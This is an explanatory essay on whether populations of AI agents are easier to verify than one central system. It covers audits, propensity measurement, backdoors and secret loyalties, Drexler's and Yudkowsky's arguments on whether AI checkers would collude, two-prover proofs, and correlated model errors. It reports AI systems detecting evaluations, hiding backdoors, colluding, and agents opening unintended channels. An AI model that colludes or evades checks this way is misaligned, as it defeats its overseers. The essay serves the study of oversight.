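# Are many distributed AI agents easier to verify than one central system?

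## What does it mean to verify one AI system, or a population of them?

An AI agent is an AI model running with a task, a memory and tools to act with, such as a web browser or a company's payment system. Companies now run agents in groups of hundreds or thousands. Some people hope that powerful AI built this way will be easier to check than one large system that does everything, because each part is smaller and the parts can check one another. Whether they are right depends partly on facts and partly on what they mean by "check" and "many separate agents", each of which can mean several things.

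Most AI safety research has focused on single systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this focus may be mistaken. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. The paper's reasoning is largely economic: the best model costs too much for most jobs, so buyers choose cheaper specialists and link them together. An inspector may then have no single system to test or developer to question.

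### Agents, copies and populations

Suppose a chain of a hundred supermarkets uses an AI agent to order stock for one shop. The agent's task is to keep the shelves full, its memory holds past sales, and its tools let it place orders with suppliers. If the chain uses a second agent with the same model for a shop in the next town, it has two *copies*, meaning agents that run the same model weights. (A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds.) Copies can still behave differently, since their instructions and memories may differ.

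A *population* is a group of AI agents that run at the same time and can affect one another. For example, a hundred agents that each order for one shop from the same warehouse form a population, even if they never exchange messages. When one agent orders the last pallet of rice, the other ninety-nine find none in the stock list. The stock list is a *channel*, a route by which one agent can affect what another perceives, whether or not its designers intended it. A *central system* is one AI system under one operator that does the same work as the population. Here it would order for all hundred shops.

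*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a larger population, in which the AI developer Anthropic set 1,000 agents to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check step by step. One agent led and 999 helped, and all of them ran an early version of the same model. Each had its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine with no internet access, and could reach the others only through a shared code repository and a shared database, where agents claimed tasks and left notes.

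In practice, the operator of a central system runs a large model as thousands of copies at once, each handling a different request. An inspector can treat these copies as one system as long as they cannot affect one another. Once they read one another's work, they are a population under one owner. Which of the two an operator has depends on the channels between the copies, and operators can get this wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages, though the company had meant to isolate them.

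### Verification and audits

*Verification* means gathering enough evidence to justify confidence that a system has a stated property. For example, the supermarket chain might want to verify that its ordering agent never spends more than 10,000 dollars in a day without a manager's consent. An *audit* is one bounded examination of the system by someone other than the system, and it supplies some of that evidence. An outside accountant could spend two weeks testing the agent on invented sales figures and reading its past orders.

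In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They use "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. The audits they propose do both, and give auditors access to information that the developer keeps from the public. They grade the results by four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while the highest would rule out material deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

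Verification checks a system against a stated property, which can be poorly chosen. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates defining a system's purpose from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. An agent could never exceed the 10,000-dollar limit even though the limit is ten times too high.

The property also has to be about the right object, whether that is each agent or the whole population. "No agent spends more than 10,000 dollars a day" is a claim about each of a hundred agents. "The chain spends no more than 200,000 dollars a day" is a claim about the population, and a hundred agents that all keep to their own limit could still spend 1,000,000 dollars a day, five times the chain's limit. An inspector who wants to verify the claim about the chain has to explain how evidence about single agents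 supports it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component in isolation and treat the result as sufficient for the whole.

Audit conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers update models, customers change the software around them, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. This matters for agents that keep a memory even if nobody changes the model, because a month later their memory will contain things that no auditor has seen.

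### What it can do, what it tends to do, whom it serves

An inspector may want to establish what a system can do. For example, could the ordering agent get round its spending limit if it tried, perhaps by splitting one large order into twenty small ones? Inspectors usually test this by giving the agent the task and the tools and seeing whether it succeeds. A success shows that the agent has the ability, but a failure may only show that the tester gave it bad instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes this as the difference between competence (having a capability) and performance (displaying it successfully). It is therefore much harder to support a claim that a system *cannot* do something than a claim that it can.

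What a system tends to do is different from what it can do, just as many people could steal from the till but never do. Researchers call these tendencies propensities, and regulators have begun to ask about them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to examine propensities, such as a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact, as well as capabilities.

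Measuring a propensity takes a different kind of scale from measuring a capability. In item response theory, the standard mathematics of exams, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer rises with the test-taker's ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends this model to propensities, where more can be worse. Each test item has a lower and an upper bound, and a system does well on the item if its propensity lies between them. For example, an ordering agent can be so cautious that it leaves the shelves empty, or so bold that it fills the warehouse with fish it can't sell. A capability is the special case with no upper bound.

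Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, built 28 scales of this kind, from risk aversion to need for power, each running from −3 to +3. They report that in earlier work, adding measured propensities to the known demands of each task improved predictions on reading tests in which half the questions have no answer in the passage. A model's tendency to answer anyway matters a great deal on such tests. But the instruments are still rough. One language model wrote the new test items, each with an intended range of suitable tendencies, and another judged the range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of the items, and to within one step at both ends on 83.2%.

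AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a large scientific review, reports that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This further weakens test questions as evidence of a model's tendencies. Logs of an agent's ordinary work do not require a convincing test, though an agent that knows about the logging may still adapt to it.

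A clean log can bound how often an agent breaks its limit, but it can't show that the agent never does. Suppose the ordering agent breaks its limit on a fraction p of days, and that the days are independent of one another. The chance of n clean days in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean days are still compatible with a true rate of one breach in every 1,000 days. A hundred shops collect 3,000 days of records in a month, which looks like an advantage of having many agents, provided that a day in one shop is independent of the same day in another. The calculation also covers only conditions like those in the log, so it doesn't cover a shortage that has never happened before.

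Verifying a system also means checking whom it serves. An agent can be capable and well behaved in every test, yet act for someone other than its owner when it matters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes several kinds of tampering that vary in severity. In a mild case, an attacker plants biased text in a model's training data and the model acquires a political slant, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. A backdoor is worse, since the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The most severe kind is a secret loyalty, where the model works toward the attacker's goals in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger.

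Behaviour alone is weak evidence here, because an attacker can design the backdoor to stay inactive during tests. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security holes only when it detects both American software and a second trigger, such as a certain company's name, so a tester would have to guess both. Planting a backdoor need not take much data either. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights).

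The more useful evidence comes from the model's history and internals. Records of the training data show where each part came from, and tamper-proof logs show who had access to the weights and who changed them. With *white-box access*, an auditor can examine a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input) as well as its outputs, and can look for traces of hidden behaviour that no test has triggered. None of these methods is mature, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. In a population, agents may also become loyal to one another.

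### What "distributed" can mean

If the supermarket chain announces that its ordering is "distributed", it could mean several things. It may run many agents or use many different models. The shops may have many owners, each of whom can change or stop only their own agents. Or the agents may communicate over many separate channels, so that no single stock list or message board reaches all of them. Each of these can be true without the others.

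Computer network designers ran into this confusion earlier. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, complained about it in a 2017 essay. He distinguishes how many machines a system has, how many people or organisations control them, and whether the whole behaves like a single object or a swarm. A content delivery network, which stores copies of web pages near their readers, has many machines controlled by one company. A blockchain has no single controller, yet its computers maintain one agreed record.

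For AI agents, it also matters which model each one runs, and an agent's name or job is a poor guide to that. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are separate products, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A chain that bought both to get a second opinion would be asking the same model twice. Agents with different jobs can also run identical weights, because the software around a model supplies its instructions and tools, and can make one agent a document reader and another a programmer.

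The channels between agents also vary. The 1,000 agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem ran on 1,000 virtual machines but shared one database. This makes an auditor's work easier, because most of what passes between the agents is in one place, but it also means that a false note in the database can reach every agent.

### Three cases and a fair comparison

Most of what people have in mind when they talk about distributed AI falls under one of these cases:

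1. **Many copies, one owner.** The chain runs one model in all hundred shops, and the agents share a warehouse. The Fermat team is a real example.
2. **Many different models, one owner.** The chain buys or trains several models, perhaps so that one can check another's orders, and still controls all of them.
3. **Many different models, many owners.** A hundred independent shops each choose their own model and order from the same wholesalers. Agents already work in shared codebases and markets, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that their dealings with one another could come to outnumber all dealings that involve people.

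The cases start with a central system whose copies cannot affect one another, then change roughly one thing at a time, which makes it possible to ask which changes help the inspector and which hurt. The agents first gain channels between them, then run different models, and then have different owners. The list omits a common arrangement in which many owners rent the same model from one developer. This arrangement resembles the third case in who is in charge and the first in what is running, and which resemblance matters depends on the argument being made.

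To show the effect of distribution, a comparison must use a central system and a population with the same total capability, doing the same work, so that only the division into parts differs. A hundred weak agents are surely easier to check than one very powerful system, but their weakness would explain the difference. The central system must also be compared with all hundred agents rather than a single one, because the alternative to trusting it is trusting all of them.

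Total capability here means what the group can do together. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent finds a company's filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent assigns the tasks and writes up the result. None of the four could produce the report alone. Adding up the members' scores would miss what the population can do and make it look safer than it is.

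Real comparisons rarely meet the standard. Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem twice in 2026. In September, dozens of agents directed by a researcher took 11 days and used about 6 billion output tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces. A later team of 1,000 agents, as Martin reports, had no researcher steering it and took 28.7 hours and a third as many tokens. The later team also ran a newer model, used different tools and started with 47 lemmas proved in the first attempt. If an auditor found one team easier to check than the other, the number of agents would be only one of several possible reasons.

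## Why would many separate agents be easier to check?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) remains the fullest case for distribution. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each doing one kind of task. One service translates, another designs bridges, another looks for faults in the designs, and some develop new services. Earlier writers had long imagined a single artificial mind that has its own goals and improves itself until it can do everything. Together, the services could do whatever that mind could do, and people would have many more places to look inside and intervene.

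### Bounded services

Drexler's services perform tasks that are limited in scope and duration, and these limits affect how a system tends to behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of final goals would give an intelligent system reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost anything. Drexler replied that this holds for goals about the future with no natural end. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however intelligent it might become. Seizing more computers would only waste effort, and developers who train for efficiency would tend to remove such a habit.

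An inspector could also take one component, such as a model that predicts which plans people would approve of, and test it in several settings apart from the rest. Drexler thinks the results would be easier to interpret than those from testing the same ability inside a general agent, which might have reasons to deceive the tester. Developers can limit what a component knows, how large it is and what it remembers from one task to the next without understanding its internals.

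A narrow task doesn't require a small or ignorant system, though. Drexler points out that good translation draws on knowledge of history, sport, chemistry and human motives. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had narrow assignments, but each ran a general model. In such a system, instructions and permissions limit what each agent does, and an inspector has to verify that those limits hold.

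Some useful jobs also have no obvious bound. Drexler gives the example of a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then crash a power grid to make sure they do.

### When is collusion fragile?

Engineers routinely ask for several competing designs, send them to independent reviewers and pay people to attack them. Drexler wants AI systems to check one another in the same way. The worry is that the reviewers might collude with the systems they review, against the intentions of the people in charge. He therefore considered question-answering systems far more capable than any human, assumed that each might lie, and asked which arrangements would stop them from backing up one another's lies.

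Suppose that one system designs a dam with a hidden weakness, and that other systems have the job of finding flaws in it. Drexler listed five conditions in 2019 that make collusion fragile, and in 2022 he added a sixth, on communication:

- **Many participants.** Every critic able to spot the weakness has to keep quiet, so each extra critic is one more that the conspiracy needs.
- **Sensitivity to defectors.** A single critic that points to the weak spot should be enough to stop the dam. If a majority vote decided, a partial conspiracy would do. The condition also needs engineers who can confirm a flaw once a critic has pointed to it, or else they can't tell a real warning from a false one.
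- **Diversity.** Critics with different training and an objective of finding faults have less to gain from helping the designer, and find it harder to guess what the others will do.
- **Constrained communication.** The critics receive the drawings but cannot talk to one another, or to the designer. This is the condition from 2022.
- **Single decisions that the others cannot observe.** Members of a price cartel keep their bargain partly because they will meet again and can punish a cheat. A critic that answers once, remembers nothing and never sees the other answers can neither punish nor reward.
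- **Little shared knowledge of the situation.** A critic that sees only the spillway may not know how many other critics there are, or which flaw it would have to overlook.

Drexler argues that engineers would want most of these features anyway. Competing proposals improve quality, fixed models without memory give stable results, and a system needs only the information relevant to its task.

The later 1,000-agent Fermat team met the first condition but not those on diversity and communication, because its agents used one model and shared a database. This was a sensible way to get the proof done, and fairly safe in this respect, because a proof-checking program decided whether each step was valid. Two agents that agreed to overlook an error would have gained nothing. A team designing a dam would have no such program to check its work.

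Research on human groups gives some independent support for diversity and limited communication. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than one very capable system. They cite the long dispute over stomach ulcers. Most researchers moved on after an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, but a few kept pursuing the idea, and it turned out to be right. Models of scientific communities also show that tightly connected groups with uniform methods tend to settle too early on whatever looked good first, while semi-independent clusters keep rival ideas going for longer. This argument about discovery also applies to finding a flaw in a dam. But it doesn't address collusion, because scientists who miss a cause of ulcers aren't trying to hide it.

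### Would much smarter systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks Drexler's conditions would fail against systems much smarter than their designers. If twenty such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he considers it hubris to expect a human arrangement to stop them from cooperating. Their goals don't need to be similar, as long as they are not exact opposites. The systems may not need to exchange messages either, because each can model the others' likely reasoning and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return. Humans can't take part because they can't predict the systems well enough.

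Suppose a system gains 1 if it joins a conspiracy and all the others join too, loses 1 if it joins and any of them exposes the conspiracy, and gets 0 if it stays out. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others join is above one half. With one partner, a system needs to be just over 50% confident in that partner. With nineteen partners who choose independently, it needs to be more than 96% confident in each, since 0.964 to the power of 19 is about one half. Adding systems therefore makes conspiracy harder, as Drexler says. But if all twenty reason alike, a system that can predict one of the others can predict them all, and the threshold falls back to about 50%.

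Drexler first argues that the burden of proof is on critics. He claims that some arrangements resist collusion, and a critic can't refute this by describing others that don't. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would need something close to a theorem that all sufficiently capable systems collude, and Drexler has seen no explicit argument of that kind. His logic seems right, but an operator choosing an arrangement also needs to know how likely it is to resist collusion, and a proof that a safe design exists doesn't establish that.

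Drexler's second answer addresses the worst case, in which systems are clever enough to infer that others like them exist. Such systems would also infer that there are systems unlike them, some with the job of exposing deception, and would see that collusion is risky. This helps if the differences between the systems are real and large. Copies are a harder case, and Drexler accepts that for some purposes an inspector should treat several copies as a single source of information. He adds that isolated copies still cannot coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge. Inspectors can also rerun a copy from a saved state many times to see when it lies.

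Yudkowsky grants that developers might get relatively weak systems not to cooperate, but he asks what use they would be once someone builds stronger ones. Drexler replies that systems limited to bounded tasks could still excel at engineering and planning and help people build defences before the stronger systems arrive.

People also disagree about which design is easier to monitor. Yudkowsky would rather have one system that works on a single engineering problem and never thinks about minds, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to. That alarm would be useless for systems that check one another, because they have to think about deception constantly. Drexler's conditions don't remove this drawback of mutual checking. Yudkowsky's alternative has a weakness too, since it depends on an alarm that can reliably read a system's thoughts, and he does not think it is likely to work.

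David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, takes a middle position. He is convinced that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this requires large ensembles and careful design. He agrees with Yudkowsky about two systems in an unconstrained contest, and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems grow more capable. His example is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The calculation above fits his view only if the members of the large ensemble don't all reason alike.

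Dalrymple also favours giving AI systems jobs where they cannot affect whether the result is correct. A branch-and-bound program, for example, looks for the cheapest delivery route by ruling out whole groups of routes that it can prove are too expensive. An AI system can suggest which group to examine first. Bad suggestions slow the program down but cannot make it accept a wrong answer.

### One prover or two

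Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, defines exactly when a weak inspector can rely on answers from a powerful system it doesn't trust. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with modest computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. The verifier can choose its questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover must have only a very small chance of convincing it of a false one.

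Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of a table with 2¹⁰⁰ cells, where a short formula in 100 variables gives the number in each cell. The verifier can't add them up. It proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the prover for a polynomial that gives the subtotal for each value of the first variable, and checks that the subtotals add up to the claimed sum.
2. It picks a random value for that variable, and asks the prover to defend the subtotal that the polynomial gives there.
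3. It repeats this for each remaining variable, until the claim concerns a single point, where it can work out the formula itself.

If the sum is false, so is the first polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so with about a million possible values, a liar has at most about a three-in-a-million chance of escaping detection in each round. Over 100 rounds, the total chance of escaping is at most about 0.03%.

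Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that methods of this kind work for every problem in the class PSPACE, and interactive proofs with one prover cannot go beyond it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A typical example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. The computer can explore one line of play after another, reusing the same small amount of memory, though it might need longer than the age of the universe.

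With a second prover, the verifier can question the two separately, as police do with suspects. The provers may have agreed on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the other is being asked. Suppose they claim that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the countries on either side. It asks the second prover for the colour of just one of those countries, chosen at random. The provers pass if the first prover's two colours differ and the second prover's answer matches the first prover's colour for that country.

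The second prover sees only one country at a time, so in any round its possible answers amount to one fixed colouring of the map. If the claim is false, that colouring has the same colour on both sides of at least one border. When the verifier picks that border, the first prover has to name two different colours, so it contradicts the second prover's colouring on at least one of the two countries. On a map with 1,000 borders, the provers have at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing each round, and a more than 99% chance of being caught within 10,000 rounds.

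If the provers can talk during the questioning, the second learns which border the first was asked about and repeats the same colour. They pass every round, even on a map that nobody can colour, because neither has to commit to a whole colouring. Two provers that share every question can do exactly what one prover could, so the verifier can again check only problems in PSPACE.

When the provers cannot communicate with each other, the verifier can check every problem in the class NEXP. In these problems, a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. A question of 100 symbols might need a proof of about 10³⁰ symbols. One such problem comes from a map with 2¹⁰⁰ countries, laid out by a short rule. If the map had one bad border, simple spot checks would almost never find it. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund solved this by having the provers encode their answer so that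 an error anywhere shows up in a large share of the checks.

NEXP contains all of PSPACE, so a second isolated prover never makes the verifier worse off. Whether it helps depends on whether NEXP is strictly larger. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) says that complexity theorists believe it is but have not proved it. The same post reports that Bouland and colleagues had completed the first oracle separation of the two kinds of proof, which means that two provers can do more than one in an imaginary world where everyone may consult a certain black box. This is only weak evidence about the real world, because the theorems that tie interactive proofs to PSPACE and NEXP do not carry over to such worlds.

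AI systems have since settled several old questions in the field, but apparently not whether PSPACE and NEXP differ. Aaronson (2026) reviewed the results of late November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, and they include the exact exponent for multiplying matrices but no proof that the two classes differ. The more famous question of P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Both questions are hard for a similar reason, because a proof must rule out every possible algorithm of a certain kind, including those that nobody has thought of.

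The two-prover theorem requires much less than Drexler does. Two provers are enough, and they may share the same weights, goals and a plan agreed in advance. The theorem therefore holds even with the silent cooperation that worries Yudkowsky. Provers that predict each other perfectly have no advantage over provers that rehearsed together, because neither prover can predict the random questions the other will be asked. Debate lacks this protection because each side hears what the other has said.

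But the advantage comes from isolation rather than distribution, so the owner of a central system can get it by running two sealed copies and questioning them separately, and a population whose agents share a database loses it. The theorem also covers only claims with an exact meaning. It may cover "this design satisfies these equations," but it does not cover "this agent serves its owner." And it establishes only that an answer is right, not what the prover will do when nobody is questioning it.

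### What the case assumes

No such protocol exists for most of what an inspector wants to know, and the case for distribution then depends on the agents making different mistakes. Ten critics that all overlook the same weakness in the dam are about as useful as one, and critics that share a model or training data may well overlook the same weakness.

The inspector must also know every channel between the agents, because even a small leak can defeat the protection. In the map example, the first prover needs only ten yes-or-no signals per round to tell the second which of the 1,000 borders it has answered about, and the pair then passes every time. Drexler assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system because the systems are digital, as OpenAI's engineers presumably did until the incident of July 2026.

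The last assumption is that safe parts make a safe whole. Proving a property of a whole from properties of its parts and the interfaces between them is called *compositional verification*. The two-prover protocol has such a proof, which covers the verifier, both provers and the rules for who hears what. Nobody has a comparable proof for a collection of AI services. Interactions among services could produce harmful agent-like behaviour, which Drexler lists as an open problem. Such behaviour could appear even if every service passed its own tests.

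## Do many copies give many independent checks?

*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail on the same case more often than independent systems would, for example when all the critics of a dam overlook the same weakness. As a result, a large panel of checkers can catch few more errors than one or two checkers would.

### Counting the checkers that matter

Suppose n checkers are about equally reliable, and the average correlation between their errors is r. When r is 0, one checker's error says nothing about another's, and when r is 1 they always err together. If each verdict has variance σ², the average of n independent verdicts has variance σ²/n. Correlation adds a term for every pair of checkers, which brings the variance up to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of independent checkers that would do equally well is therefore

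n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.1, 100 checkers are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and with r = 0.5, to about 2. This equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.5 an operator who goes from 100 checkers to a million gains almost nothing.

An inspector may care more about how often every checker misses the same fault. Suppose five checkers each miss 20% of faults. If they do so independently, all five miss 0.2⁵ of the faults, or 0.032%. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, so that all five miss the same 10% of faults. Each checker also misses a ninth of the other faults, but all five almost never miss the same one. Together they miss about 10% of faults, roughly 300 times as many as before. Testing the checkers one at a time would not reveal this, because each still misses 20%. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same blind spot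 would still leave that 10% uncaught.

The correlation in this example is about 0.44, so the five checkers are worth 1.8 independent ones. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs do not determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose faults come in four equally common kinds. Three checkers all miss the first kind, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Each checker then misses half of all faults, and any two both miss a quarter, as two independent checkers would. The correlation is zero for every pair, so the formula gives three independent checkers. Yet all three miss the same quarter of the faults, twice the one in eight that full independence would give.

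Chen also measured the gap, using 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The question format also mattered a great deal. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on ten. Some model in a large group will probably pick the right option from a list by luck, but a critic looking for a flaw in a dam has no list to pick from.

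### Programs written apart

Software engineers relied on independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to one another, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six programs never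 failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 joint failures, a tenth as many.

Some of the shared faults came from ordinary gaps in understanding. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

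Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper covered one application and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

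Voting still cut failures by about two-thirds, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that went by majority. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed less than once in the million tests, on average. An inspector who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the risk more than a hundredfold.

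Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader study, with 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting gave less than 30% of the gain expected from independence. The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt.

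### Why models fail together

Copies share all their weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They can still differ by chance, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the shared errors from the random ones in a test where 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The random errors had correlations close to zero between runs of one model, so averaging many runs removes them. Averaging does not remove the model's typical error on each question, which is the same for every copy. Even between different models, these typical errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions.

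Different models share errors partly because they learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Some agreement beyond random choice is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, even to people. But the differences between pairs suggest that shared origins also matter. In the larger set, having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, as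 was having the same architecture (the basic design of the network).

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.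 It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is unclear.

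If the trend continues, checkers will become less independent just as their work becomes too difficult for people to check. Both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier, but Chen's results from June 2026 suggest the problem persists.

Models can also be related through a teacher. Developers often train a new model, the student, on text that another model wrote, and the student can pick up traits that the text doesn't seem to contain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025:

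1. They gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. They collected its answers to requests that had nothing to do with the trait, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. They trained a student model on those answers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, and it had become more likely to choose cats.

The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student can pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss the influence. If the trait were a habit of overlooking some kind of fault, a developer who checked the training data for signs of it would see only numbers.

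Researchers disagree about how widely this happens. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in several OpenAI models and an open model from Alibaba. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small set of added ones. If that is right, other forms of training may not pass traits on in this way. The evidence that models share ordinary mistakes doesn't depend on whether LoRA is the cause.

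### What a mixed panel adds

An operator can avoid identical weights by choosing models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

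Some of these sentences are ambiguous, which could lead any group to make the same mistakes. But Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about four to six independent judges on the same kinds of question. There is a similar difference in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three leading models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

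Different brands helped Kohli's panel surprisingly little. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, from rival companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why such a modest difference does so little for safety. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

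p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both would then accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, the difference Gorbett and colleagues measured between same-family and mixed pairs with one method, would reduce this to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate instead would reduce it to 2.0%. Across the 15 open-weight models tested, mixed pairs shared slightly fewer errors with one method of reading the models and slightly more with another.

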